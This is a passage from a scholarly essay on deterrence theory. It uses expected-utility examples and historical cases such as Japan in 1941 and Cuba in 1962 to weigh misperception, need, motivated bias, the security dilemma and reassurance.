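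Take the challenger with a 0.7 chance of winning, for which attacking is worth 100 − 90*q*. Suppose it puts *q*, the chance that the defender resists, at 0.1 when the right figure is 0.9. It expects an attack to be worth 91, but the attack is really worth 19. The defender's resistance will probably surprise the challenger, but it would have attacked even with the right estimate, because 19 is still better than the status quo. Attacking is its dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the defender does. Even when the challenger has no dominant strategy, a mistake about *q* changes its decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold between attacking and holding back.

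Stein's historical example is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940 and 1941. He uses Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's rankings of the outcomes, shown below with the American ranking listed first (4 is best).

| | Japan gives ground | Japan stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **US gives ground** | Compromise (2, 2) | Japan gets its way (1, 4) |
| **US stands firm** | US gets its way (4, 1) | War (3, 3) |

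The United States does better by standing firm whatever Japan does, and the same is true for Japan. If each expected the other to back down, the war would have surprised both, but neither would have acted differently had it known the other would stand firm. Stein therefore warns against treating surprise as evidence that a mistake caused a war. He thinks the American reaction to the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan surprised Soviet leaders, but that they would almost certainly have invaded for regional reasons even if they had expected it.

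The Japanese example is less secure than the table suggests. The table ranks war above compromise for Japan, but many Japanese leaders expected a limited war, followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Jervis attributes this expectation to their belief that the United States didn't care enough about the stakes to make an all-out effort, though he suspects that the belief was partly motivated. If they had foreseen the war that followed, they might have preferred to compromise. So a mistake about American resolve may have influenced the numbers in the table. Stein's condition is still right, but a historian who applies it has to ask where each side's preferences came from.

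Mistakes about an opponent can cause a war or prevent one. Stein suggests that Soviet leaders put missiles in Cuba because they expected the United States to accept them, as it had accepted the Berlin Wall. They might have acted differently if they had known it would not. But if the Americans were not prepared to fight over the missiles, a second Soviet mistake, overestimating American resolve, helped end the crisis peacefully.

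Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, adds that it can be hard even to identify a misperception, let alone assess its effect. A historian has to establish what a leader believed and what was true, and then what the leader would have done with better information.

### Do the errors cancel out?

A defender of rational deterrence theory can reply that people who act under uncertainty will often be wrong without being irrational. Stein distinguishes miscalculating the future from misperceiving the present. Every share sold in the stock market crash of October 1929 had a buyer, and usually either the buyer or the seller had misjudged the future price, without necessarily misperceiving the present. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, and he was not necessarily wrong just because no war followed.

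Jervis accepted much of this. Evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and a government that changed its view with every report would have no policy. Scientists also explain away odd results. In 1795, the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. But scientists who pursued every odd result would get nothing done. Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis pointed out that he fitted each German action to his existing view, just as Chamberlain did. At the 1989 symposium, Jervis still treated it as an open question whether biases in handling information count as departures from rationality.

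A supporter of the theory can also argue that random errors will cancel out. Suppose 100 challengers face a defender that will fight with probability 0.9, but half of them put *q* at 0.8 and half at 1. The first fifty attack, though accurate beliefs would have stopped them all. Another 100 face a defender that will fight with probability 0.75, and half of them put *q* at 0.65 and half at 0.85. Only fifty attack, though all of them would have done so with accurate beliefs. The total is 100 attacks, the same as if nobody had made a mistake, so a scholar counting wars would find that the theory had done well. But the defender with the stronger threat still suffered fifty attacks that accurate beliefs would have prevented.

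Errors can cancel even in this limited way only if they are as likely to go one way as the other. A review of the new edition of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes biases as systematic errors that recur predictably in particular circumstances. If leaders' errors are like this, a model that assumes accurate beliefs will go wrong in predictable ways.

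Errors in different parts of a calculation may also reinforce each other. In late 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. The Finns who thought that granting it would have grave consequences also believed that the Soviets would drop the demand if Finland refused, while those who thought Finland could safely concede believed that the Soviets would fight. The harm a base would do had little logical bearing on how determined the Soviets were to get it, so Jervis suspected that people were avoiding a hard choice. He thought the Finns who wanted to concede were probably right on both points, which would mean that their opponents were wrong on both.

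The evidence that errors generally make war more likely is weaker. The experiments with playing cards, numerical ranges and police students concern biases that can make a challenger either too bold or too cautious, depending on what it already believes. Two other errors, assuming that one's own peaceful aims are obvious and seeing a plan behind every act, are more consistently dangerous, but Jervis offered historical examples of them rather than experiments. He also proposed that decision makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are, because he knew of more cases of false alarm than of false security. But he conceded that false alarms might be worth tolerating if failing to notice a real enemy would do much more harm.

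A bias that depends on prior beliefs is still systematic, because anyone who knows those beliefs can predict the error. If challengers fit evidence to their existing views, a state with a reputation for weakness should find it especially hard to deter them, even when its forces and interests are as strong as another state's. Jervis drew this conclusion, and expected such a reputation to change only if the state took an obviously high risk or fought despite heavy losses. He called the idea plausible but acknowledged that it still lacked empirical evidence.

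## Lebow and Stein on need, domestic pressure and motivated bias

Unmotivated errors can make a challenger too timid as easily as too bold, so it is hard to show that they make war more likely overall. Lebow and Stein were more interested in errors that push towards attack. They thought leaders in serious trouble, at home or abroad, come to feel they must challenge a rival, and then persuade themselves the challenge will work.

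### Four assumptions about challengers

Their argument in the 1989 symposium begins with the point that rationality alone predicts very little. Deterrence theories make up for this with further assumptions about the challenger, and Lebow and Stein identified four:

- It is instrumentally rational.
- It wants to make gains and will take risks to get them.
- Domestic politics does not constrain it.
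- It knows whether it is the challenger or the defender.

They then argued that studies of actual crises contradict these assumptions. If so, a theorist can keep the axioms of rational choice and still be unable to say when threats work. They concluded that the theories are badly specified and describe "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments."

This criticism is too harsh on some versions of the theory. Achen and Snidal's inequality can describe a challenger that is trying to avoid a loss, and a theorist can count a leader's troubles at home as part of *S*. But Lebow and Stein thought such additions made the theory too flexible. They quoted the political scientist Dwain Mefford, who called the number of propositions one could attach to the core of rational choice "disturbingly large". Lebow objected similarly to proposals to add honour, ideology and obligations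 to allies, because the theory doesn't explain how much weight each should get. He is right that this makes prediction difficult, but a challenger whose motives are hard to weigh may still be rational.

### Opportunity and need

Lebow called deterrence theory a theory of opportunity because it assumes the challenger is hostile and predicts an attack whenever the defender looks weak or irresolute. He and Janice Gross Stein proposed a theory of need instead, most fully in *Beyond Deterrence* (1987). A state driven by need acts to escape a worsening position at home or abroad, and may do so even when the defender looks strong.

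| Situation | Theory of opportunity | Theory of need |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defender, pressing need | Challenge | Challenge |
| Weak defender, no pressing need | Challenge | Probably no challenge |
| Strong defender, pressing need | No challenge | Challenge likely |
| Strong defender, no pressing need | No challenge | No challenge |

The theories disagree only in the middle two rows. Lebow considered the weak defender in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) and argued that states generally do not attack just because they have a temporary military advantage. The United States, for example, had a clear strategic advantage over the Soviet Union through the 1950s and did not use it to start a war. A supporter of deterrence theory can answer that such a war would have been terribly destructive anyway, or that Americans were fairly content with the status quo. Anyone who gives the second answer accepts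 Lebow's main point that challengers' motives vary and theorists have to find out what they are.

Lebow's evidence about strong defenders comes from *Between Peace and War*. He studied brinkmanship crises, in which the challenger expects its adversary to abandon a commitment rather than fight. In most of them, the defender had defined the commitment clearly, publicised it repeatedly, had the means to defend it and gave every sign of being willing to fight. The challengers went ahead anyway, and most of them then had to back down or go to war.

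Lebow thought historians should judge a commitment's credibility by how it would have looked to a disinterested third party. Otherwise they could dismiss every failure of deterrence by saying the challenger must not have believed the threat. In the model's terms, he compared the challenger's *q* with the estimate an impartial observer would have made.

The high rate of failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory also predicts many failed challenges if the prizes are large enough. With the base numbers, a rational challenger attacks even when it correctly expects an 80% chance of resistance. Lebow's stronger evidence is that the challengers expected their adversaries to back down, whereas a rational challenger taking such a gamble would have expected a fight.

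Lebow attributed some challenges to opportunity rather than need, including India's invasion of Pakistan in 1971 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. He thought Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980 was a mixture of the two. Iraq saw that Iran was in disarray after its revolution, but it also feared that Ayatollah Khomeini would try to spread the revolution to Iraq.

*A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* reworks three standard deterrence games using prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose when outcomes are uncertain. According to prospect theory, people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they hope to escape a loss. Suppose the status quo is worth −10 to a challenger and *q* is 0.95. Attacking is worth −14, so the threat should deter the challenger. But the status quo is a certain loss, whereas an attack might succeed, so a leader who can't bear that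 loss may take the gamble. A theorist can build a fixed taste for risk into the utilities, but it is harder to allow for a taste that changes according to whether a leader sees the same outcome as a loss or as a missed gain.

### Domestic pressure

The challengers in Lebow's brinkmanship crises usually felt threatened by foreign rivals, domestic opponents or both, and believed that only a successful challenge could save them. Lebow left open whether they were right, and his argument depends only on their belief. He and Janice Gross Stein found similar pressures behind Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982.

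Domestic pressure matters in the model because a leader may not want what is best for the country. Suppose a president expects to be overthrown if he does nothing, and also if he loses a war. A war he has a 40 percent chance of winning gives him a 40 percent chance of staying in power. If he cares only about staying in power, he will fight even if he is certain that the defender will resist. The country, which would bear the deaths and expense of the war, might be much better off at peace.

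The defender can see the other country's army but may know very little about that country's president's enemies at home. It may calculate that the other country has nothing to gain from a war and wrongly conclude that its own threat will work.

### Which side is the challenger?

A driver who believes that the parking space belongs to him will see the baker's sign as an attempt to take it, and will think he is defending his property if he parks there. Governments can also disagree about which side is defending itself. At a 1987 meeting with former American officials about the Cuban missile crisis, three Soviet officials said that Khrushchev had sent the missiles partly to deter an American invasion of Cuba. Washington had regarded the missiles as a challenge that it needed to deter.

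The inequality is still valid in such a case, but a theorist would have to apply it to both sides. Each government has its own *S* and its own fears about what will happen if it does nothing. A model with one satisfied defender and one ambitious challenger leaves out half of these, and a defender that thinks this way will not ask whether its own actions look like an attack.

### From need to wishful thinking

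The assumption of instrumental rationality is the hardest of the four to test. Lebow and Stein focused on how leaders come to hold their beliefs. They cited Egypt's minister of war, who estimated in May 1967 that his forces could handle the American Sixth Fleet if it intervened on Israel's side. They asked whether Achen and Snidal would dismiss his estimate as psychopathological reasoning outside the theory, or accept it as the sort of systematic miscalculation that makes deterrence fail.

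Lebow's explanation for such beliefs starts with a leader who faces two threats. Doing nothing seems intolerable because of a crisis at home or a worsening position abroad, but challenging a rival could lead to a disastrous war. The leader looks for a safer option, finds none, and settles on the challenge as the least bad choice. He is then under pressure to believe it will succeed. Because he knows he can't back down, he expects the other side to do so.

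Lebow took the psychology from Irving Janis and Leon Mann's work on decision making. They used the term "bolstering" for how people make an unattractive choice easier to live with, for example by exaggerating its benefits, playing down its costs or telling themselves that any harm is a long way off. Bolstering can help people act when every option is bad, but it also discourages them from looking for better options before they choose and makes them ignore warnings afterwards.

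A whole government can end up doing this. Once officials know what their leaders want to hear, they tend to report it, and the leaders take the reports as confirmation. Lebow found this pattern in Germany in 1914, in the United States before China entered the Korean War in 1950 and in India before its border war with China in 1962.

In July 1914, German leaders wanted to support Austria-Hungary, their main ally, against Serbia. But the politicians did not want to be responsible for a European war, and the generals were not sure they could win one. According to Lebow, they escaped this dilemma by believing that Austria could fight a limited war in the Balkans without the other great powers joining in, despite many signs that they would.

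The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished reasoning motivated by a desire for an accurate conclusion from reasoning motivated by a desire for a particular one, which produces motivated bias. A leader considering war has both motives, since wishful thinking is comforting but a mistake could be ruinous. Kunda also argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need to find reasons that seem plausible to them. If so, a defender can still influence a leader who badly wants to attack by leaving him fewer plausible reasons to expect the defender to surrender. Lebow was more pessimistic and thought even elaborate efforts to show resolve might have little effect once a leader had committed himself.

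### What need and bias do to the calculation

Need and motivated bias often occur together, but they affect the challenger's calculation differently. Need lowers *S*, the value of leaving things alone. Suppose a state's position is getting worse, so that *S* is −40. With the base numbers, attacking is worth 100 − 120*q*, which is −20 even if the challenger is certain that the defender will fight. A threat can deter this challenger only if it makes war worse. The challenger is still rational, like the driver who parks in front of a tow truck because his child needs the clinic.

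Motivated bias distorts a leader's estimate of *q*. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 and the true value of *q* is 0.9. Attacking is then worth −8, so the challenger should hold back. But if its leader has convinced himself that *q* is only 0.6, attacking seems to be worth 28, so he attacks.

Of these two claims, only the one about motivated bias contradicts the theory. In an expected-utility calculation, what people want and what they believe are separate. A leader whose position at home gets worse has a stronger reason to attack, but he has learned nothing about whether the defender will fight, so *q* should stay the same. If Lebow is right, the fall in *S* makes *q* fall too. (A theorist could still say that the leader chose sensibly given his belief. But this would rescue the theory only by giving up the claim that challengers respond to good evidence of a defender's resolve.)

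The difference matters to the defender because a challenger that acts from need may already believe the threat completely, in which case making it more credible will achieve nothing. Overwhelming evidence might, however, change the mind of a challenger that is deceiving itself.

### Japan in 1941

In July and August 1941, the United States and other Western powers froze Japan's assets and then cut off its oil, hoping to moderate its policies. Japan was fighting a long and expensive war in China, and its leaders feared that the embargo would make the war impossible to continue and eventually leave them at their rivals' mercy. They knew that the United States had a stronger navy and a far larger economy. But they had given up hope of getting what they wanted by diplomacy, and they thought the military balance would never again be as favorable to them.

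This belief can make waiting look very damaging. With the base numbers, a war now is worth −20 to a challenger with a 0.4 chance of winning. If it expects that chance to fall to 0.1, the same war would be worth −50 later. If it also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will have to fight eventually, and that otherwise it will end up at 0, waiting is worth −40. Fighting now therefore looks better, even though the challenger expects it to leave it worse off than it is today.

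In December, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Its planners relied on surprise and air power to make up for their weakness, and hoped an early victory would lead the United States to accept a settlement. Instead, the attack enraged the American public so much that President Roosevelt and General Marshall had trouble keeping the main war effort directed at Germany, which they considered the greater danger.

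Leaders who bomb another country's fleet can hardly doubt that it will resist, so *q* was close to 1. They misjudged what sort of war would follow. In the model, this wishful thinking lowers their estimate of *c*, the cost of the war. Suppose the war would cost the challenger 200, but its leaders believe it will be short and cost 60. The table compares attacking with leaving things alone when resistance is certain.

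| | Leaders expect a long war (attack worth −160) | Leaders expect a short war (attack worth −20) |
|---|---|---|
| **No pressing need (*S* = 0)** | Hold back | Hold back |
| **Pressing need (*S* = −40)** | Hold back | Attack |

With these numbers, it takes both need and wishful thinking to cause a war. A contented state would not have wanted even the short war, and a desperate state that foresaw the long war would have accepted the embargo.

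Lebow argued that the Japanese military chose limited war because it was the only kind they could hope to win, and then convinced themselves that the United States would agree to fight that way. If they reasoned in this order, the belief looks motivated. But they may instead have known that a short war was unlikely and gambled on it. In the example, a challenger with *S* at −40 must be about 86 per cent sure of a short war before attacking makes sense. If the embargo had reduced *S* to −120, a 29 per cent chance would be enough. The more desperate Japan's leaders were, the less they needed to deceive themselves, and historians can't measure their desperation precisely enough to tell from the decision alone whether they did.

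### Kaufmann's test

Other cases have the same problem. Germany's chancellor in 1914, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, may have been taking a calculated risk, hoping that a local war would divide Russia, France and Britain and accepting that it might become a European one. During the war, he told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that it had in a sense been preventive, which sounds more like need than self-deception. Jervis thought that American leaders in the autumn of 1950 had simply assumed China could see they meant it no harm, whereas Lebow thought they had ignored Chinese warnings because they were committed to advancing through North Korea. Either explanation would account for the Americans' surprise when China intervened.

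In *Out of the Lab and into the Archives* (1994), Chaim Kaufmann proposed a way to tell such explanations apart. A researcher uses archival documents to trace how officials' beliefs changed as they received new information, then compares those changes with the ones that rational updating, unmotivated bias and motivated bias would each produce.

Suppose an official puts *q* at 0.6 and then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the defender means to fight as if it is bluffing. By Bayes's rule, the official should raise *q* to about 0.82. An equally strong report that the defender is bluffing should lower it to about 0.33. The official's hopes should not affect either figure.

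If the official accepts the good news and dismisses the bad, this could be motivated bias. But someone who already expected the defender to back down might do the same without wanting any particular outcome, because people fit new evidence to old beliefs. The most useful officials to study are therefore those who expect one thing and hope for another. If an official expects the defender to fight but badly wants it to back down, unmotivated bias would make him resist reports of a bluff, while motivated bias would make him seize on them. Timing can also help distinguish the two, because expectations alone can't easily explain why an official would grow more dismissive of equally good warnings once he has committed himself to a challenge.

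Kaufmann applied the method to German decision making in the Moroccan crisis of 1905 and 1906. Germany had challenged France's growing control of Morocco and ended up almost alone at the conference called to resolve the dispute. Kaufmann found that motivated bias explained German officials' beliefs better than the alternatives did.

This is better evidence than a list of leaders who turned out to be wrong, because it directly compares motivated bias with rational updating. But it comes from one crisis, so it can't establish how often wishful thinking causes a threat to fail. The documents are also an imperfect guide to belief. An official who wants his government to issue a challenge has reason to write that the other side will back down, whether or not he believes it.

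## When threats provoke and reassurance works better

A challenger driven by need attacks because it finds its situation increasingly intolerable, and the defender's precautions may be part of the reason. Suppose the challenger puts *q*, the chance that the defender will resist, at 0.85. With the base numbers, attacking is worth −2 and the status quo (*S*) is worth 0, so the challenger holds back. The defender wants a larger margin for error and moves troops to the border, which raises *q* to 0.95 and lowers the value of attacking to −14. But if the challenger takes the troops for the first stage of an invasion, its estimate of *S* may fall to −20, and it will now prefer to attack even though the defender's threat has become more credible.

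### Two models of how wars start

Two views of the Cold War prompted Jervis's dissertation. Scholars now call them the deterrence model and the spiral model. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) also calls them the World War II and World War I models, respectively.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side wants | To expand | To be safe |
| The mistake behind the war | An aggressor underestimates the defender's will to fight | Each side overestimates the other's hostility |
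| What makes matters worse | Concessions that look like weakness | Threats that look like preparations to attack |
| What to do | Stand firm | Conciliate |
| Standard example | The 1930s | The years before 1914 |

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, course notes from 2017, the deterrence model involves two mistakes. First, a government makes a concession, hoping to satisfy its rival. Then the rival expects it to give way again and ignores its final warning. Britain and France made concessions to Hitler for years, and in the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight.

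In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival, and the rival becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse. The government concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Before the First World War, for example, Germany built a powerful navy, and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain. He said Germany faced no such risk, because no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) agrees that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but points out that the Germans knew the British navy could seize their trade and colonies in any quarrel.

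A threat that would stop an aggressor persuades a frightened state that an attack is coming, while a concession that would calm a frightened state encourages an aggressor to ask for more.

Jervis acknowledged that neither world war fits the model it is used to illustrate very well. He thought that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier and on better terms, but there would still have been a war. He also suspected that Germany would have fought in 1914 even if it had known that Britain, France and Russia would all fight back. Knowing that the war would last four years might have stopped the leaders of 1914, but that knowledge concerns the nature of war rather than anyone's intentions.

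### The security dilemma

A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any country with a coast or colonies had reason to fear that navy, whatever the British meant to do with it.

Jervis explained the problem with a story from Rousseau. Some hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and they all prefer stag to rabbit. But if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who suspects that someone else will leave had better leave first.

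Two states that want only security each choose between arming and holding back. Suppose each values the outcomes as follows.

| | The other holds back | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 2 | 1 |

Let *r* be the probability a state assigns to the other state holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*r*, and arming is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. The two are worth the same when *r* is 0.5. If the state puts *r* at 0.6, holding back is worth 1.8 and arming 1.6, so it holds back. Suppose its rival then makes a threat, meaning only to discourage an attack, and *r* falls to 0.4. Holding back is now worth 1.2 and arming 1.4, so the state arms. Its rival sees this and has reason to arm too, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had held back.

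Richard Perle, a former American assistant secretary of defense, once said that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the arms, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted some money. That waste is the difference between 3 and 2 in the table. But Perle's reasoning assumes that a peaceful Soviet Union would keep holding back after the United States armed.

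Officials can also overlook mutual restraint. In 1903, a British army memorandum considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one.

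How much trust a state needs depends on how badly it would suffer from holding back alone. If that outcome were worth −2 instead of 0, *r* would have to reach 0.75 before restraint made sense. If it were worth 0.5, an *r* of one third would be enough. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a disturbance on the Continent became dangerous, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to intervene in other countries' affairs, and this claim threatened those countries.

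This assumes that both states would be content with mutual restraint. Suppose one of them is greedy and values arming alone at 4, because it could then take what it wants. Arming is now worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 3*r*, which is more than the 3*r* it expects from restraint, however much it trusts the other state. No reassurance will stop it from arming. Jervis therefore thought that disputes over the two models are mostly about what a particular adversary wants.

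### Suspicion without bias

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Andrew Kydd (1997) showed that spirals can happen without psychological bias. In his model, a state may be greedy or may want only security. Its rival doesn't know which, or what the state believes about the rival's own aims. Both choose whether to build up their arms, and each learns something from the other's choice.

In one of the equilibria, greedy states and security seekers that fear the other side build, while security seekers that trust it hold back. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is greedy, and half of security seekers are frightened enough to build. Out of 100 rivals, 30 build from greed, 35 build from fear and 35 hold back. If a rival builds, the chance that it is greedy rises from 30 per cent to 30 out of 65, or about 46 per cent, so a perfectly rational government should become more suspicious.

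Bias can make this much worse. A government that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious will see no reason for anyone to fear it. It will therefore conclude that any rival who builds must be greedy, and its suspicion will jump from 30 per cent to 100 instead of 46.

Kydd also found that weak states, and states that would suffer greatly from arms races and wars, are especially likely to hold back from building arms to show that they are peaceful. This is a little surprising, given that vulnerability made Austria more aggressive. But a weak state may not be able to do much about its weakness, and if building arms would barely improve its chances in a war, it gives up less by not building them.

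### Gestures that cost something

Before the First World War, the German kaiser told a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* that he was building his navy to use against the Japanese. This claim, which a greedy ruler could have made just as easily, did nothing to reassure the British, and relations got worse.

Kydd argued that a reassuring gesture has to be risky enough that a greedy state won't make it, but not so risky that a security seeker won't either. Suppose a state would gain 10 if its rival came to trust it. By giving up some tanks, a security seeker would lose 4, because it would be slightly less safe, and a greedy state would lose 12, because it was planning to use them. Only the security seeker would give up the tanks, so the rival can learn from the gesture which kind of state it faces. Both kinds would make a speech, because they lose nothing by it. A security seeker might lose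 30 by disbanding its army, and then neither kind would do it.

Kydd later developed a fuller account of how such gestures build trust, and Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes (2021) tested it in a laboratory in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. The signals had effects in the predicted direction, but the players cooperated less often than the theory predicts, and their rate of cooperation depended on how much they initially trusted each other. If governments behave similarly, costly gestures will work least well between the most distrustful rivals, which need them most.

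Governments may also fail to notice a conciliatory gesture. Threats tend to be dramatic, whereas a country that withdraws its troops or doesn't build a weapon may attract little attention. Jervis notes that the Soviet Union withdrew its forces from Finland after the Second World War and signed the 1955 treaty that restored Austria's independence, but American leaders drew few conclusions from either. When Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces in the mid-1950s, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, attributed the cuts to a threatening motive.

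Scholars still disagree about how much reassuring gestures can achieve. Sebastian Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) offers a more hopeful model, in which cooperation can change what the other side wants. A peaceful state may therefore have reason to keep cooperating even after a hostile response, though two peaceful states can still end up in conflict.

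### Cuba in 1962

In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) use declassified documents and interviews with officials from both sides to argue that deterrence helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev made nuclear threats and falsely claimed to be ahead in nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration responded by speeding up the American weapons programme, announcing that the United States was well ahead, and deploying Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Kennedy regarded these as sensible precautions. Soviet officials later testified that they had felt less and less secure, and Lebow and Stein conclude that the American measures helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba.

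Kennedy then warned publicly that he would not tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba. He didn't expect Khrushchev to send any, and he was partly trying to relieve domestic pressure to invade the island. But Khrushchev had already decided to send them and went ahead in secret. When the Americans discovered the missiles, Kennedy's warning made it far harder politically for him to accept them.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about 3,500 nuclear warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, roughly ten times as many as the Soviets could use against the United States, but both sides made concessions. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy pledged not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Lebow and Stein credit the settlement to the "reality of deterrence", meaning that both leaders knew a nuclear war would be a catastrophe.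 They blame the crisis itself on the "strategy of deterrence", the threats and arms build-ups meant to exploit the fear of such a war.

A supporter of rational deterrence theory could accept much of this account, since leaders who back away from a war because of the damage it would do are behaving as the theory predicts. The evidence about motives is also disputable. Soviet officials had an obvious reason to describe the deployment as defensive. Lebow and Stein themselves report that Khrushchev was confident Kennedy would not go to war over the missiles, which suggests Khrushchev saw an opportunity as well as a need. Still, a leader can feel threatened and also think he has found a safe way out, and the American measures gave Khrushchev more reason to feel threatened.

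They also compared the nuclear balance with Soviet behaviour from the late 1940s to 1985, asking scholars and former officials to rank Soviet challenges by their gravity. The most serious came in 1948 to 1952 and 1959 to 1962, when the United States was far ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Soviets were most restrained when they were weakest. But there are only a few periods of serious challenge to compare, and American leaders may have built more weapons because they expected trouble, so the pattern can't establish that American strength provoked the challenges.

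In October 1973, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to stop the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. According to Lebow and Stein, Brezhnev had never intended to send any, and the alert only angered and humiliated the Soviet leaders. An American official could easily have counted the alert as a success, since no Soviet troops arrived. Lebow and Stein compare nuclear deterrence to arsenic, which doctors once used to treat syphilis and which can cure or kill depending on the dose.

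### Reassurance and the charge of appeasement

Reassurance means taking steps to reduce an adversary's fear or need, and so its reason to attack. In the model, it raises *S*. No threat of an ordinary war could deter the desperate challenger with *S* at −40. If the defender can raise *S* to −10, perhaps by lifting an embargo or pulling back some troops, a threat can work, but only if *q* is above about 0.92.

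This is a reason to use reassurance alongside threats. In the 1989 symposium, George and Smoke wanted to broaden deterrence to include positive inducements. They noted that Schelling had briefly discussed promises as well as threats, and that Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had been urging more attention to forms of reassurance that could supplement or replace deterrence.

The obvious objection to reassurance is that it is appeasement, which Britain and France tried with Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare describes when concessions are most dangerous. An aggressor that knows it is an aggressor will assume everyone else knows too, and take any concession as weakness. A strong state is more likely than a weak one to think its threats produced the concession. Giving in to an illegitimate demand also sets a wider precedent than giving in to a fair one. But some states sincerely believe their unjustified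 demands are justified, and standing firm against them may be riskier than it looks.

A concession can also change the balance of power. In 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications along with the territory. With the base numbers, if a concession raised the challenger's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.7, no threat could deter the challenger.

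So a government needs to know what its adversary wants, and it often can't find out. Jervis says that soon after the Second World War the United States asked Stalin what he wanted, and that British officials often discussed asking Hitler the same question. He also cites a historian who thought that even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the tsar had known that the British were reading them, he could have used them to deceive, so the British would have had little reason to believe them.

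A government that guesses right may not have reasoned any better than its critics. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, recognised soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm to overturn the status quo. He explained this by saying he "knew the Germans better" than the military officials who disagreed with him. Jervis found it unclear whether Vansittart had more evidence than they did.

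Escalating threats can also come from a real conflict of aims rather than just fear. The United States and Japan grew steadily more hostile through the 1930s, but Jervis thought this mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan would not give up dominating China and the United States would not accept it. Historians have had the same argument about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that neither Britain nor France wanted the war and that they blundered into it by magnifying a small dispute. Geoffrey Blainey replied that they had been fighting for mastery of North America from the start.

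### Seeing the other side's point of view

If spirals come from failing to see how one's actions look to others, imagining oneself in the adversary's position might help. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both publics, especially the Chinese. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation.

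Their explanation is that the exercise can backfire when people see a threat to their own country's identity or goals. This makes sense if the other side's view is alarming. An American who imagines how Beijing sees a disputed island may realise for the first time how badly Beijing wants it. Allison Abbe (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that using perspective-taking to correct misperception carries risks.

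*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalysed data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation in the South China Sea dispute. But in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Mark Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in 2020 and 2023 and tried four other ways of making them less suspicious, such as asking them to consider that the two economies depend on each other, or that each country's defensive steps might frighten the other. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat.

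People may also find the deterrence model easier to believe. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people intuitively favour standing firm and hitting back, while careful thought tends to lead them towards diplomacy. They found support in an experiment that put people under time pressure and in a large collection of Cold War texts from American foreign policy officials. The finding is odd because strategists usually present deterrence as the product of cool calculation.

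### Threats and assurances together

Jervis advised governments that can't discover an adversary's intentions to choose a policy that won't fail disastrously if they have guessed wrong. They should show that they are ready to fight and also willing to consider the other side's interests. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had worked out how to do this.

Taiwan illustrates the difficulty. If the United States sends the island more weapons and American officials visit more often, China may become surer that the United States would fight, which raises *q*. But China may also become surer that it will lose Taiwan for good if it waits, which lowers *S*. An American assurance not to support formal independence could raise *S* again, but if the United States gave it too eagerly, China might start to doubt that the United States would fight at all.

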